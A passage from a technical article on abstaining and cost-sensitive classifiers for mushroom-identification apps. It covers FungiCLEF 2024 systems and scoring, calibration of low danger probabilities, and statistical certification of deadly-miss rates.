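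If abstentions go to a human expert, the expert's time may be limited. The *bounded-abstention* model, which Guan attributes to the computer scientist Tadeusz Pietraszek, caps the share of cases on which the classifier abstains and minimises the cost of errors among the rest. The developer must specify the ratio of *M* to *F*, but not an abstention cost. An expert who can check 30 of every 100 photographs should get the 30 whose best answer has the highest expected cost. If the lowest expected cost among those 30 is 0.8, the developer has in effect set *c* at about 0.8.

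Franc and colleagues prove more generally that setting a cost for abstention, capping the selective risk and capping the abstention rate all lead to the same form of rule, which answers when the expected cost of the best answer is low enough. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) likewise finds that the best classifier under a capped abstention rate is also the best one for some fixed abstention cost. The choice therefore depends mostly on which of these numbers a developer can justify. A cap on abstention is hard to justify for an app with no expert behind it, because after heavy rain the cap could force the app to answer on photographs it would otherwise decline.

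### Reading thresholds from a curve

Several methods choose thresholds from a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of dangerous specimens the app flags against the share of edible ones it flags by mistake. The curve can be drawn without deciding how bad each error is, and the network's scores don't have to be accurate probabilities as long as they rank specimens well.

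Tortorella's original method does use costs. The costs and the proportions of the two classes determine the slopes of two straight lines, and the points where these lines touch the outer edge of the curve give the two thresholds. If the slopes come out in the wrong order, abstaining has no benefit. Tortorella tried this on 768 medical records, using a small neural network to detect diabetes. When missing a case cost 100 and a false alarm cost 50, the network abstained on 15% of diabetic patients and 18% of healthy ones in the test set. When both error costs were four times as high and the cost of abstaining stayed the same, it abstained on 70% and 57%. Abstaining improved the overall result in both cases.

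Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, cap the abstention rate separately for each class instead of using error costs. Their method starts with the thresholds at the two ends of the ROC curve, where it abstains on nearly everything, and moves them inwards until both caps hold. They compared it with bounded abstention on four data sets. In one, only 335 of 4,177 cases belonged to the more important class. With an overall cap of 30% and equal error costs, bounded abstention abstained on 73% of these rare cases but only 27% of the common ones, and it recognised only 26% of the rare cases it classified. With caps of 30% per class, the new method abstained on 28% of the rare cases and recognised 83% of those it classified.

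Weighting the errors equally was a poor choice for bounded abstention here. When Guan and colleagues weighted missing a rare case twice as heavily, the older method recognised 73% of such cases. The result still matters for mushrooms, because a single limit on abstention lets an app decline to identify most deadly specimens and still look helpful on average.

In Guan's MOBA, a search program first finds many pairs of thresholds for which neither error rate can fall without the other rising, and a person then picks one. A panel of mycologists might find it easier to choose between "one deadly miss in 1,000 and 40% false alarms" and "one in 200 and 15%" than to assign a numerical weight to a death.

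### Learning when to abstain

In the methods so far, the developer adds thresholds after the network has learned to name species. A network can also learn during training when to abstain. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes a network with a second output, a score between 0 and 1, and the program answers only if this score is above 0.5. A third output, used only in training, makes the network learn from every example. Without it, the network could overfit to the cases it is confident about, according to *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026).

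*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds abstention to the list of classes, so a network that classifies 1,000 species has a 1,001st option. Training resembles betting on a horse race in which the gambler may keep some of the stake. Betting everything on the right species pays the most, but holding money back limits the loss when the prediction is uncertain.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating *p* by training classifiers on simpler yes-or-no questions. For mushrooms, one classifier could learn whether *p* is above 0.005 and another whether it is above 0.5. The app labels the mushroom "edible" if both classifiers output no and "dangerous" if both output yes. Otherwise it abstains. Training therefore focuses on the two thresholds, where a small difference in *p* changes the advice.

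The case for learned abstention is strongest when the network ranks a deadly specimen as safer than a harmless one. Suppose it gives a death cap a danger probability of 0.002 and a field mushroom 0.01. No threshold can block the death cap and clear the field mushroom. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that rescaling the probabilities hardly helps, because it rarely changes their order. A method that uses more information can change the order, for example by learning that the network is often wrong when only the cap is visible. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, argues more generally that thresholding a classifier's confidence is usually not the best rule unless the classifier is the best possible one.

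An easier remedy is to use different thresholds for different classes. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and separate thresholds do better. An app could require more confidence for "field mushroom", which has deadly lookalikes, than for an edible species that has none.

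In experiments, learned abstention does not consistently beat simple thresholding. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) compares methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. At an answer rate of 90%, thresholding had an error rate of 2.89%, against 2.43% for SelectiveNet, 2.19% for Deep Gamblers and 1.93% for the paper's own method. Part of the last gain came from a better classifier, since that method also made fewer errors when it answered every case. On one data set in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), thresholding did slightly better than SelectiveNet at the same answer rate, with an error rate of 10.3% against 11.4%. SelectiveNet did better at 85%, but both differences were within the margins of error. Grandvalet and colleagues also found no significant gain from their own learned method on four medical data sets, though they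 tested it with equal error costs, which favour the simpler approach.

These comparisons don't show which method would miss fewer deadly mushrooms, because none of them treats one kind of error as worse than another. A learned method that builds the error penalties into training, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues' does, also has to be retrained whenever *M* changes. A developer who thresholds *p* can keep the same network and set one cutoff for the lone forager and another for the family of four. Elkan likewise recommends training the classifier on the data as they are, then using its probability estimates to work out the best decision.

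## Cost-sensitive rules tested on mushroom photographs

FungiCLEF, an annual competition in identifying fungi, has tested unequal error penalties on mushroom photographs. In 2023 its organisers introduced a score that penalises mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one by 100 and the opposite error by 1, the same values as *M* and *F* in the earlier examples. They used it again in 2024, when several teams designed their programs around it.

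### The data and the three scores

Picek, Šulc and Matas (2024) describe the second of these contests in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*. The training data came from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, where members of the public post their finds and experts check the species. It included 295,938 photographs of 1,604 species, with the date, location and habitat of each find and the material the fungus grew on. Only 49 of the species count as poisonous, and they account for about 4% of the photographs, according to figures in *Say No to the Poisonous Fungi* by Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), one of the competing teams.

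The organisers kept the test data secret and ran each team's program on them. The test contained 22,412 observations, each consisting of one or more photographs of the same specimen. Of its 1,398 species, 649 were absent from the training data, and the correct answer for those was "unknown". Each program received three scores, on which lower is better:

- Track 1 is the share of observations that get the wrong answer.
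- Track 2, the poisonous-confusion loss, charges 100 for each deadly miss and 1 for each false alarm, then averages over all observations.
- Track 3 is the sum of the other two and decided the ranking.

Calling a death cap a destroying angel adds 1 to a program's penalty on Track 1 but nothing on Track 2, because both species are poisonous.

Seven teams took part. Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer (2024) explain the winning system in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*, and Etheredge (2024) describes the runner-up in *OpenWGAN-GP for Fine-Grained Open-Set Fungi Classification*. Tan and colleagues came third. The organisers supplied a simple network as the baseline.

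| System | Track 1 | Track 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 0.311 | 0.090 | 0.401 |
| Etheredge | 0.244 | 0.163 | 0.407 |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.390 | 0.072 | 0.462 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.500 | 0.651 | 1.151 |

The official overview lists the winner's Track 3 score as 0.362, but that score is from an earlier, public part of the test. All scores in the table are from the final part.

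### What a loss of 0.072 means

The lowest poisonous-confusion loss was 0.072. If deadly misses caused all of it, there were about 7 per 10,000 observations. The actual number could be lower, because false alarms also add to the loss. For example, four deadly misses and 320 false alarms per 10,000 observations would give the same score.

The 10,000 observations are of all kinds of mushrooms, most of them edible, so this figure is not the share of poisonous mushrooms mistaken for edible ones. The overview does not say how many specimens were poisonous. Seven misses would be about 3% of the poisonous specimens if there were 250 of them, and 7% if there were 100.

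The organisers did publish these rates a year earlier. Picek, Šulc and colleagues' *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* reports that the best team classified 5.31% of poisonous specimens as edible and 2.05% of edible ones as poisonous, with a Track 2 loss of 0.153. These three numbers are consistent only if about 2.5% of the observations were poisonous. The 2024 test used different observations, so its poisonous share may have differed.

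The 2024 scores are based on small counts. The organisers used 80% of the test set for a public leaderboard during the contest and the other 20%, about 4,500 observations, for the final, private leaderboard. A loss of 0.072 on the private set means that at most three deadly mushrooms were mistaken for safe ones.

A program that labels every mushroom poisonous would never miss a deadly one, and its Track 2 loss would be the share of edible mushrooms, just under 1. The baseline's loss of 0.651 is only about a third lower.

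### How the winning system works

Wolf and colleagues started from a standard image network and added four things. They measured the effect of each on a separate validation set.

The first addition trains the network to predict the genus as well as the species from the same image features, with a *genus loss* when it gets the genus wrong. This cut the poisonous-confusion loss from 0.220 to 0.181 and barely changed the species error. Wolf and colleagues think it helped because most genera in the data contain only edible species, so a network that keeps those genera together is less likely to confuse their members with poisonous species in other genera. The genus prediction is used only in training, and the user never sees it.

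The second addition, *poisonous reranking*, can change the answer after the network has produced its probabilities. The program outputs the most probable poisonous species if its probability exceeds the highest probability for any species divided by a factor α. Otherwise, it outputs the most probable species overall. Suppose the network assigns 60% to field mushroom and 8% to destroying angel. With α = 10 the threshold is 6%, so the program outputs "destroying angel", but with α = 5 the threshold is 12%, and the answer remains "field mushroom".

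| α | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 0.410 | 0.181 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.144 | 0.555 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.106 | 0.518 |
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.076 | 0.492 |
| 20 | 0.421 | 0.079 | 0.500 |

At α = 10, reranking removed more than half of the poisonous-confusion loss and added only six wrong names per 1,000 observations. It needs no retraining, and a developer could add it to an existing app with a few lines of code.

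The third addition is a rule for answering "unknown" based on *entropy*, a measure of how widely the network spreads its probability. Entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* here is the probability of each species and the sum runs over all species. It is 0 when one species has all the probability and about 7.4 when all 1,604 species are equally likely. The program answers "unknown" if the entropy is above a threshold. In Wolf and colleagues' final system, the threshold is 2.5 when the leading species is edible, which corresponds to an even split among about 12 species, and 7 when it is poisonous, which corresponds to an even split among about 1,100. The program therefore almost never replaces a poisonous name with "unknown". On the validation set, a pair of thresholds lowered the species error from 0.412 to 0.376 and the poisonous-confusion loss from 0.082 to 0.074.

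Finally, giving the network the date, country, habitat and growing material along with the photographs reduced species error from 0.378 to 0.329 and poisonous-confusion loss from 0.068 to 0.051. This information is easy to collect, since a phone already records the date and place and the user can supply the rest.

For the final entry, Wolf and colleagues used α = 13, which had worked best on the public part of the test. The entry's poisonous-confusion loss was 0.090 on the private part, well above the 0.051 on the validation set.

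### Why the best factor is far below 100

If a deadly miss is penalized 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best α would be 100 with only two candidate species and accurate probabilities. The program should then name the poisonous species whenever its probability exceeds the edible one's divided by 100, which means whenever it is above 1/101. Wolf and colleagues attribute the worse result at α = 20 to the growing number of false alarms, but they don't explain why these begin to dominate at so low an α. Several features of the contest probably contribute.

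One possible explanation is the ranking score. Track 3 also adds a penalty of 1 for a wrong name, so replacing a correct edible name with a poisonous one gives a total penalty of 2, while keeping an edible name for a poisonous mushroom gives 101. The break-even factor in the two-species case is therefore about 50. This can't be the whole explanation, because α = 10 also beat 20 on Track 2 alone.

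The network also often spreads its probability over many species. Suppose the top species, an edible one, has 20%, a poisonous one has 0.5%, and other edible species share the rest. The danger probability is 0.5%, about half the 1/101 threshold for a forced choice, so the program should name an edible species. With α = 100, however, the threshold is a hundredth of the top probability, or 0.2%, so the program would name the poisonous one. With one poisonous candidate, the α that matches the cost rule is 101 times the top probability, which is about 20 here and would be about 10 if the top species had 10%.

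Unknown species make this worse. They made up roughly 30% of the validation observations in the 2023 contest, and networks tend to spread their probability widely on them. Because the scoring counts them all as edible, reranking that labels one as poisonous causes a false alarm and cannot prevent a deadly miss. This favours a smaller α.

The ratio can also lead the program to name an edible species when the risk of poisoning is too high. Suppose the top edible species has a probability of 80% and five poisonous species have 3% each. The danger probability is 15%, but with α = 10 no single poisonous species reaches the 8% threshold, so the program gives the edible name. The cost rule would avoid this because it adds up the probabilities of the poisonous species.

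Wolf and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that reranking helps, but the best value of α remains uncertain. Etheredge puts the validation set at 30,131 observations. On a set that size, the difference between 0.076 at α = 10 and 0.079 at α = 20 amounts to about one deadly miss, which is weak evidence that 10 is better. Wolf and colleagues also report no results for α = 50 or 100.

### Putting the costs into training

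Tan and colleagues merged all 49 poisonous species into one class and trained a first network to distinguish it from the 1,555 other species. If that network gives the poisonous class a probability of more than 1%, a second network, trained only on poisonous species, identifies the species. The 1% threshold is very close to 1/101.

They also trained with a *marginal expected loss*, which multiplies the probability that the network gives to each answer by the cost of that answer, then adds up the products. The costs were:

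- 0 for the right species
- 5 for a wrong species on the same side of the edible–poisonous line
- 10 for a false alarm
- 100 for a deadly miss

The penalty of 5 is included because the Track 2 costs alone would not penalize the network for mistaking one edible species for another.

On the validation set, the new loss cut the poisonous-confusion loss from 0.483 to 0.287, and adding the 1% threshold lowered it to 0.123. The share of wrong answers rose from 36.5% to 39.5% over the same two steps. Tan and colleagues tried five thresholds between 20% and 1%, and the poisonous-confusion loss fell with each reduction. They reported none below 1%, so the best threshold may be lower.

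The agreement with 1/101 is weaker evidence than it appears. This loss penalizes understating the probability of poison more than overstating it, so training encourages the network to overstate it. An output of 1% then no longer corresponds to one poisonous mushroom in 100, and a 1% threshold applies the same weighting a second time.

In the final test, this third-placed system had a lower poisonous-confusion loss than the winner, 0.072 against 0.090, but gave wrong answers for 39% of observations instead of 31%, a difference of about 350 observations. The gap in poisonous-confusion loss is smaller than the amount a single deadly miss would add, so the system may have missed one fewer poisonous mushroom than the winner, or the same number. The order was reversed on the public part of the test, which was four times as large. The winning team's best Track 2 score there was 0.070, against 0.135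 for Tan and colleagues, though teams could adjust their programs to that part.

Etheredge also added a loss for confusing edible and poisonous species, but the published formula puts the weight of 100 on edible mushrooms, whereas the contest penalizes mistakes on poisonous ones more heavily. Adding the loss still improved the Track 2 score from 0.418 to 0.307 in one comparison. If the code follows the formula, the gain came from training the network to separate the two groups, not from making it cautious.

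### "Unknown" counts as edible

The two entropy thresholds exist because of a flaw in the scoring. Track 2 has only two categories, and "unknown" counts as edible. Labeling a death cap "unknown" therefore incurs a penalty of 100, the same as labeling it a field mushroom. The difference matters to a forager, because only the "field mushroom" label suggests that the mushroom is safe.

Etheredge measured how much this matters in the runner-up system, which has a separate detector for unknown species. When the detector could overrule any name, the poisonous-confusion loss was 0.444. When the program ignored the detector whenever the leading species was poisonous, the loss fell to 0.176, although the share of wrong answers rose from 22.9% to 24.6%. The detector had often been right that the species was unknown, but when it was wrong, the penalty for withholding a poisonous name was too large.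 Tan and colleagues let "unknown" overrule poisonous names and saw the same conflict. Their entropy rule reduced wrong answers but raised the poisonous-confusion loss from 0.323 to 0.483.

The flaw also affects mushrooms that really are unknown to the program. The scoring treats them as edible even if they are deadly, so on Track 2 giving one an edible name carries no penalty, while giving it a poisonous name carries a penalty of 1. The assumption that unknown mushrooms are edible is a poor one for foragers. Etheredge notes that China traced its 1,303 reported mushroom poisonings in 2023 to 97 species, 12 of them newly discovered.

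Etheredge proposes counting "unknown" as poisonous. The table compares this proposal with the existing scoring and with a true abstention for the meadow mushroom from the earlier examples, which has a 7% danger probability.

| Output | If edible | If poisonous | Expected cost at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible species | 0 | 100 | 7 |
| Poisonous species | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |
| "Unknown", 2024 scoring | 0 | 100 | 7 |
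| "Unknown" counted as poisonous | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Abstention | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Etheredge's change would remove the penalty for caution. But "unknown" would then carry the same penalty as a poisonous name, so Track 2 would still give a program no reason to answer "unknown" rather than name a poisonous species on weak evidence. With a separate penalty for abstaining, abstention again has the lowest expected penalty for this mushroom. Abstention would also need its own label, because "unknown" in FungiCLEF means that the species is missing from the training data. A program may also need to abstain when it cannot distinguish between two species that appear many times in that data.

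The penalty for abstaining must not be too low, because a program that always abstains gets a loss equal to that penalty. At 0.5, such a program would beat the 2024 baseline but do much worse than the top three systems. At 0.05, it would beat all of them. A fourth track in 2023 had already run into this problem. Its penalties were 0.1 for calling a known species "unknown", 1 for confusing two known species and 10 for giving a known name to an unknown species. Answering "unknown" every time would have given a loss of at most 0.1, while the best team's loss was 1.9. The organisers dropped the track in 2024. Replying to jack-etheredge in *Weighting of metrics and inclusion of balanced/macro accuracy*, one of them called it "poorly designed" and said that it "allowed a very simple solution". Publishing the answer rate beside the loss would reveal a program that always abstains.

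### Costs in FungiTastic and the later contests

The FungiTastic collection, from the same group, includes a benchmark that penalizes some errors more than others. In one scenario, the suggested penalties are again 100 for a deadly miss and 1 for a false alarm. Another scenario heavily penalizes failing to notice a new species. FungiTastic's *Cost-sensitive Classification* page lists identification apps for foragers as a use and lets researchers set their own penalties. They can therefore suit different users, but teams that choose different penalties can't compare their scores.

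Picek and colleagues published no cost-sensitive results with the collection, so there is no baseline for comparison. The collection's labels also count inedible species as poisonous, so under the suggested costs, presenting a merely unpalatable mushroom as edible carries the same penalty of 100 as presenting a death cap as edible. However, the collection has a test set of 2,041 observations whose species were confirmed by DNA sequencing, which would make a count of deadly misses more trustworthy.

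The 2025 FungiCLEF contest no longer penalised dangerous mistakes more heavily than others. It focused on rare species with one to four training observations each. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) reports that 74 teams entered and that the winner scored 78.9% on the main measure, the share of observations for which the right species was among the program's five best guesses. Toxicity data were available but did not affect the score. A program that listed four edible species and then the death cap got full credit for a death cap, and one that listed five edible species for a death cap lost no more than for any other error. LifeCLEF, the research initiative that hosts the contest, ran five challenges in 2026, none of them about fungi.

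## Checking the probabilities and certifying the threshold

A rule that labels a mushroom edible only when the danger probability *p* is at most 0.005 depends on the accuracy of probabilities very close to zero. Suppose the network gives a danger probability of 0.3% to each of 1,000 mushrooms, and 30 of them are dangerous. The app clears all 1,000, although the true risk is 3%, six times the limit. Probabilities are *calibrated* when they match frequencies. If these were calibrated, about three of the mushrooms would be dangerous.

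### Correcting overconfidence

The confidence of modern neural networks tends to exceed their accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small image network of an older design with a much deeper one. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the deeper network's was well above its accuracy. This is partly because, once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by moving its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

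As a remedy, they recommend *temperature scaling*, which adjusts a single number, the temperature *T*. A network gives each species a raw score *z*, and the usual formula calculates a species' probability by dividing its e^*z* by the sum of e^*z* over all species. Temperature scaling first divides every score by *T*. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

A network that knows only two species might give a photograph a score of 6 for field mushroom and 0 for destroying angel. The danger probability is then 1/(1 + e^6), or 0.25%, and the app displays "edible". Dividing the scores by *T* = 1.5 gives 4 and 0, which raises the danger probability to 1.8%, and the app abstains. The developer chooses the *T* that makes the true labels in the calibration set most probable overall. Accuracy stays the same because *T* doesn't change which species scores highest.

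Temperature scaling cut the average calibration error from 9.19% to 1.85% on photographs of 200 bird species, the task in their study closest to mushroom identification. A more flexible method, with over 40,000 adjustable numbers for this task, raised the error to 21.13% because it overfitted the 2,897 photographs used to set them.

But the same temperature is applied to every species and every level of probability, and the common species largely determine its value. *Towards Reliable Rare Category Analysis on Graphs via Individual Calibration* (2023) describes the same problem in graph data, where the majority class overwhelms the rare ones during calibration.

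### Why a good average can hide a bad tail

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. The developer sorts predictions into bins by probability, often 15 bins of equal width, and compares the average probability in each bin, *q*, with the observed frequency, *o*. The error is the sum of *w* × |*o* − *q*| over the bins, where *w* is each bin's share of all cases. Researchers normally calculate it from the probability of the top name, but a developer can use the danger probability instead.

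Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 photographs have danger probabilities below 0.005, averaging 0.2%, but 2% of them show dangerous mushrooms. If these photographs formed one bin, its gap of 1.8 percentage points would get a weight of only one tenth in the expected calibration error. With perfect probabilities everywhere else, that error would be 0.18%, about a tenth of what temperature scaling left on the birds. The app would still clear 20 dangerous mushrooms as safe, compared with the two expected from its probabilities.

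With 15 equal bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 6.7%, so probabilities that are too high at 5% can cancel out ones that are too low at 0.3%. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that the binned error can be zero for a badly calibrated model. They add that without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably estimate the true calibration error, however large the sample. Their alternative sorts the cases by predicted probability, multiplies the errors of neighbouring cases and averages the products. If neighbours tend to err in the same direction, the average is positive. This method needs no bins, but poor calibration in a tail with few photographs still barely affects the result.

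Standard calibration measures also give a difference in probability the same weight whether the probabilities are high or low. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is extremely hard to detect, but for rare events it may matter far more than a small difference near 30%.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose a measure that suits thresholds better. For every interval of probabilities, such as everything below 0.005, they add up the differences between outcomes and probabilities for the cases in that interval, then divide by the total number of cases. The *cutoff calibration error* is the largest of these results, ignoring the sign. Developers can estimate it reliably from data, and a small value means that no sensible change of threshold could improve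 decisions much.

A small cutoff calibration error can still allow a large average gap within an interval that contains few cases. If the error is 0.18 percentage points and a tenth of all cases fall below 0.005, the average gap there can be as large as 1.8 points. Rossellini and colleagues also show that Platt scaling, the method that temperature scaling simplifies, can fail this test even with unlimited data, so a developer who has applied temperature scaling still needs to check the tail.

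### Checking the tail directly

To check the probabilities directly, the developer takes every calibration photograph with *p* at or below 0.005, adds up the danger probabilities and compares the total with the number of dangerous specimens. If 4,000 such photographs have an average danger probability of 0.1%, about four should be dangerous. Finding 12 would suggest that the probabilities are too low by a factor of three, since 12 or more would turn up only about once in 1,000 tries if they were correct.

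The check should also cover narrower bands, such as 0.001 to 0.005. The cost rule applies to each photograph, and in a wide band many very safe mushrooms can hide a risky group just below the threshold. Narrow bands contain fewer photographs, though, so finding no dangerous mushrooms in one is only weak evidence that the band is safe.

If the true rate of some failure is *b*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *b*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *b* at which this chance falls to 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *EVEREST* (2026), a paper on a solar flare forecasting system, reports that all eight of the system's forecasts above 80% were correct and describes the model as highly trustworthy in that range. With eight cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 31%. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of cleared mushrooms are dangerous, a developer would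 need 598 cleared specimens, none of them dangerous.

The calibration set must also contain dangerous mushrooms in the same proportion as users' photographs do. A developer who adds extra death caps to get enough examples will make the network's probabilities look too low, unless the calculation gives those specimens less weight.

### Selective risk and the deadly class

Developers can also judge the whole app by its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, plot selective risk against the answer rate. To draw this *risk–answer-rate curve*, a developer sorts the photographs by the app's confidence, lets it answer only the top 10%, then the top 20% and so on, and calculates the selective risk at each step.

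The curve makes it easy to compare confidence scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the error rate of a network that answered 60% of cases from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The error rate was 10% when they used the network's top probability as the confidence score, and above 20% when they used a score based on how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

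But the curve doesn't separate deadly misses from other errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show deadly species, and the app answers 8,000 photographs with an error rate of 0.5%. All 40 errors could be deadly misses, in which case the app would miss 40% of the deadly photographs. An app that called all 10,000 mushrooms edible would have an error rate of 1% and miss every deadly one.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area beneath it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this area gives too much weight to confident errors and doesn't always improve when the classifier does. They divide the errors by all cases, including those the classifier declined, and call the result *generalized risk*. In the example it is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six data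 sets using the area under the generalized risk curve instead, the ranking changed substantially on five of them.

Traub and colleagues' measure can also penalize some errors more than others. If the penalty is 100 for a deadly miss and 1 for a false alarm, 40 deadly misses in 10,000 photographs add 0.4 to the average penalty per photograph, while 40 false alarms add 0.004. But the measure is an area that averages over every threshold, and an app uses only the one its developer chose. It is therefore more useful for comparing methods in research than for deciding whether a finished app is safe.

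Choosing a threshold by selective risk is also complicated because abstaining more can raise the error rate. If an app answers 100 photographs with one error and a stricter threshold removes 50 correct answers, the error rate doubles to 2%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee for thresholds chosen under these conditions, based on how stable the choice is when the calibration data change slightly. The deadly-miss rate is simpler to control because lowering the cutoff for "edible" never increases it.

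### When abstention helps some groups less

Abstention can raise average accuracy while helping one group of cases less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five collections of photographs, X-rays and text in which networks learn misleading shortcuts. In one, networks judge how two sentences are logically related. When the network abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, widening the gap from 12 to 20 percentage points.

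On celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the network abstained more. Jones and colleagues traced this to confident mistakes, which were much more common in the worst groups. A confidence threshold removes the least confident answers, and in such a group many of those are correct.

The same thing could happen with young death caps. Suppose an app sees 100 of them and calls 60 edible and 40 dangerous. A stricter confidence threshold removes 10 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones. The error rate among the remaining answers rises from 60% to 83%, but the number of deadly misses falls from 60 to 50. The finding therefore means that abstention may prevent far fewer deadly misses in a difficult group than the average suggests, not that it causes extra ones.

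Training a network to minimise the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues did this, accuracy generally improved in every group as the networks abstained more. The method requires group labels during training. Mushroom collections already label the species, but a developer who wanted to protect users from mistakes on young specimens would also need to label each specimen's age.

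Later work has looked for fairer abstention rules. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) starts from the bounded-abstention model, which caps the abstention rate but not the errors in any single group. Rabanser and Papernot suggest finding neglected groups by training a second model to predict the network's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the network's own confidence score does, the score misses some errors.

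### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's *selection with guaranteed risk* finds a threshold that keeps selective risk below a target. The developer chooses the target and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort the calibration photographs by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the photographs that the app would answer.
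3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate from that count.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold; otherwise, try a stricter one.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time.

For *k* errors in *n* answers, the upper bound is the value of *b* at which the probability of *k* or fewer errors equals δ:

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n*−*j*) = δ, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*

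Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps, which is 13 for 5,000 photographs.

The table shows some of the results with δ = 0.001. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small images in 100 classes.

| Images | Target error rate | Error rate on new images | Answer rate |
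|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.92% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.86% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 1.87% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 4.13% | 45% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 1.64% | 26% |

The error rates stayed within their targets, but the answer rate dropped sharply when there were many classes. The guarantee also covers all errors together, so the app with 40 deadly misses would satisfy it. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave separate control of the two kinds of error to future work.

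A developer could run the same search on "edible" answers alone, so that every error would be a dangerous mushroom called edible. The bound would then limit the share of dangerous mushrooms among those the app calls edible. But that share depends on how many dangerous mushrooms people photograph, and it could double after heavy rain even if the app recognised each species as well as before.

### Certifying the deadly-miss rate

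Neyman-Pearson classification, which caps the rate of the worse error, avoids this dependence by using only dangerous specimens to set the threshold. Xin Tong, Yang Feng and Jingyi Jessica Li give a general procedure in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They first tested thresholds chosen to keep the error rate in the sample just within the cap. On 1,000 simulated data sets with a 5% cap, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%.

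Their procedure also sorts dangerous specimens from outside the training data by score, but it calculates how many of them the app may call edible. If the threshold lets through the lowest *r* of *n* specimens, the probability that the true deadly-miss rate exceeds the cap α is at most

Σ C(*n*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*n*−*j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *r*

To see why, we can imagine ranking all the world's dangerous mushrooms by the danger probability the network would give them. With a cap of 1%, the threshold is too high only if it lies above the lowest-ranked 1%. This can happen only if *r* or fewer of the *n* specimens came from that 1%, and the formula gives the probability of drawing so few.

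The earlier example had 1,000 dangerous specimens and a cap of 1%. A threshold at which ten of them are classified as edible matches the cap exactly on those specimens, but has about a 58% chance of exceeding it on new mushrooms. With five, the chance is 6.6%, and with four it is 2.9%, so a developer who wants 95% confidence can allow at most four.

The method uses only the order of the scores, so the probabilities don't have to be calibrated. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses this procedure, with a default error cap of 10% and a 10% chance of exceeding it. Those settings require only 22 specimens, but they would be far too loose for deadly mushrooms.

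### How many dangerous specimens it takes

The smallest possible sample allows no misses. Setting *r* = 0 reduces the formula to (1 − α)^*n*, and this must be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 1% cap and 95% confidence, this is 2.996/0.01005, or 298.1, so the developer needs 299 specimens. The table gives the requirements for other caps.

| Cap on the deadly-miss rate | No misses, 95% confidence | No misses, 99% confidence | One miss, 95% confidence |
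|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |

The same numbers apply when a developer tests a threshold that is already fixed. Zero misses in 20 photographs of dangerous mushrooms leaves an upper bound of 13.9% on the miss rate. Even if all 78 specimens in the Australian app test had been dangerous and an app had missed none, the bound would have been 3.8%. If the 2024 FungiCLEF test had the same share of poisonous observations as the year before, it contained about 560 of them. That is enough to certify a cap of 1% if the classifier misses no more than one, but far too few to certify 0.1%.

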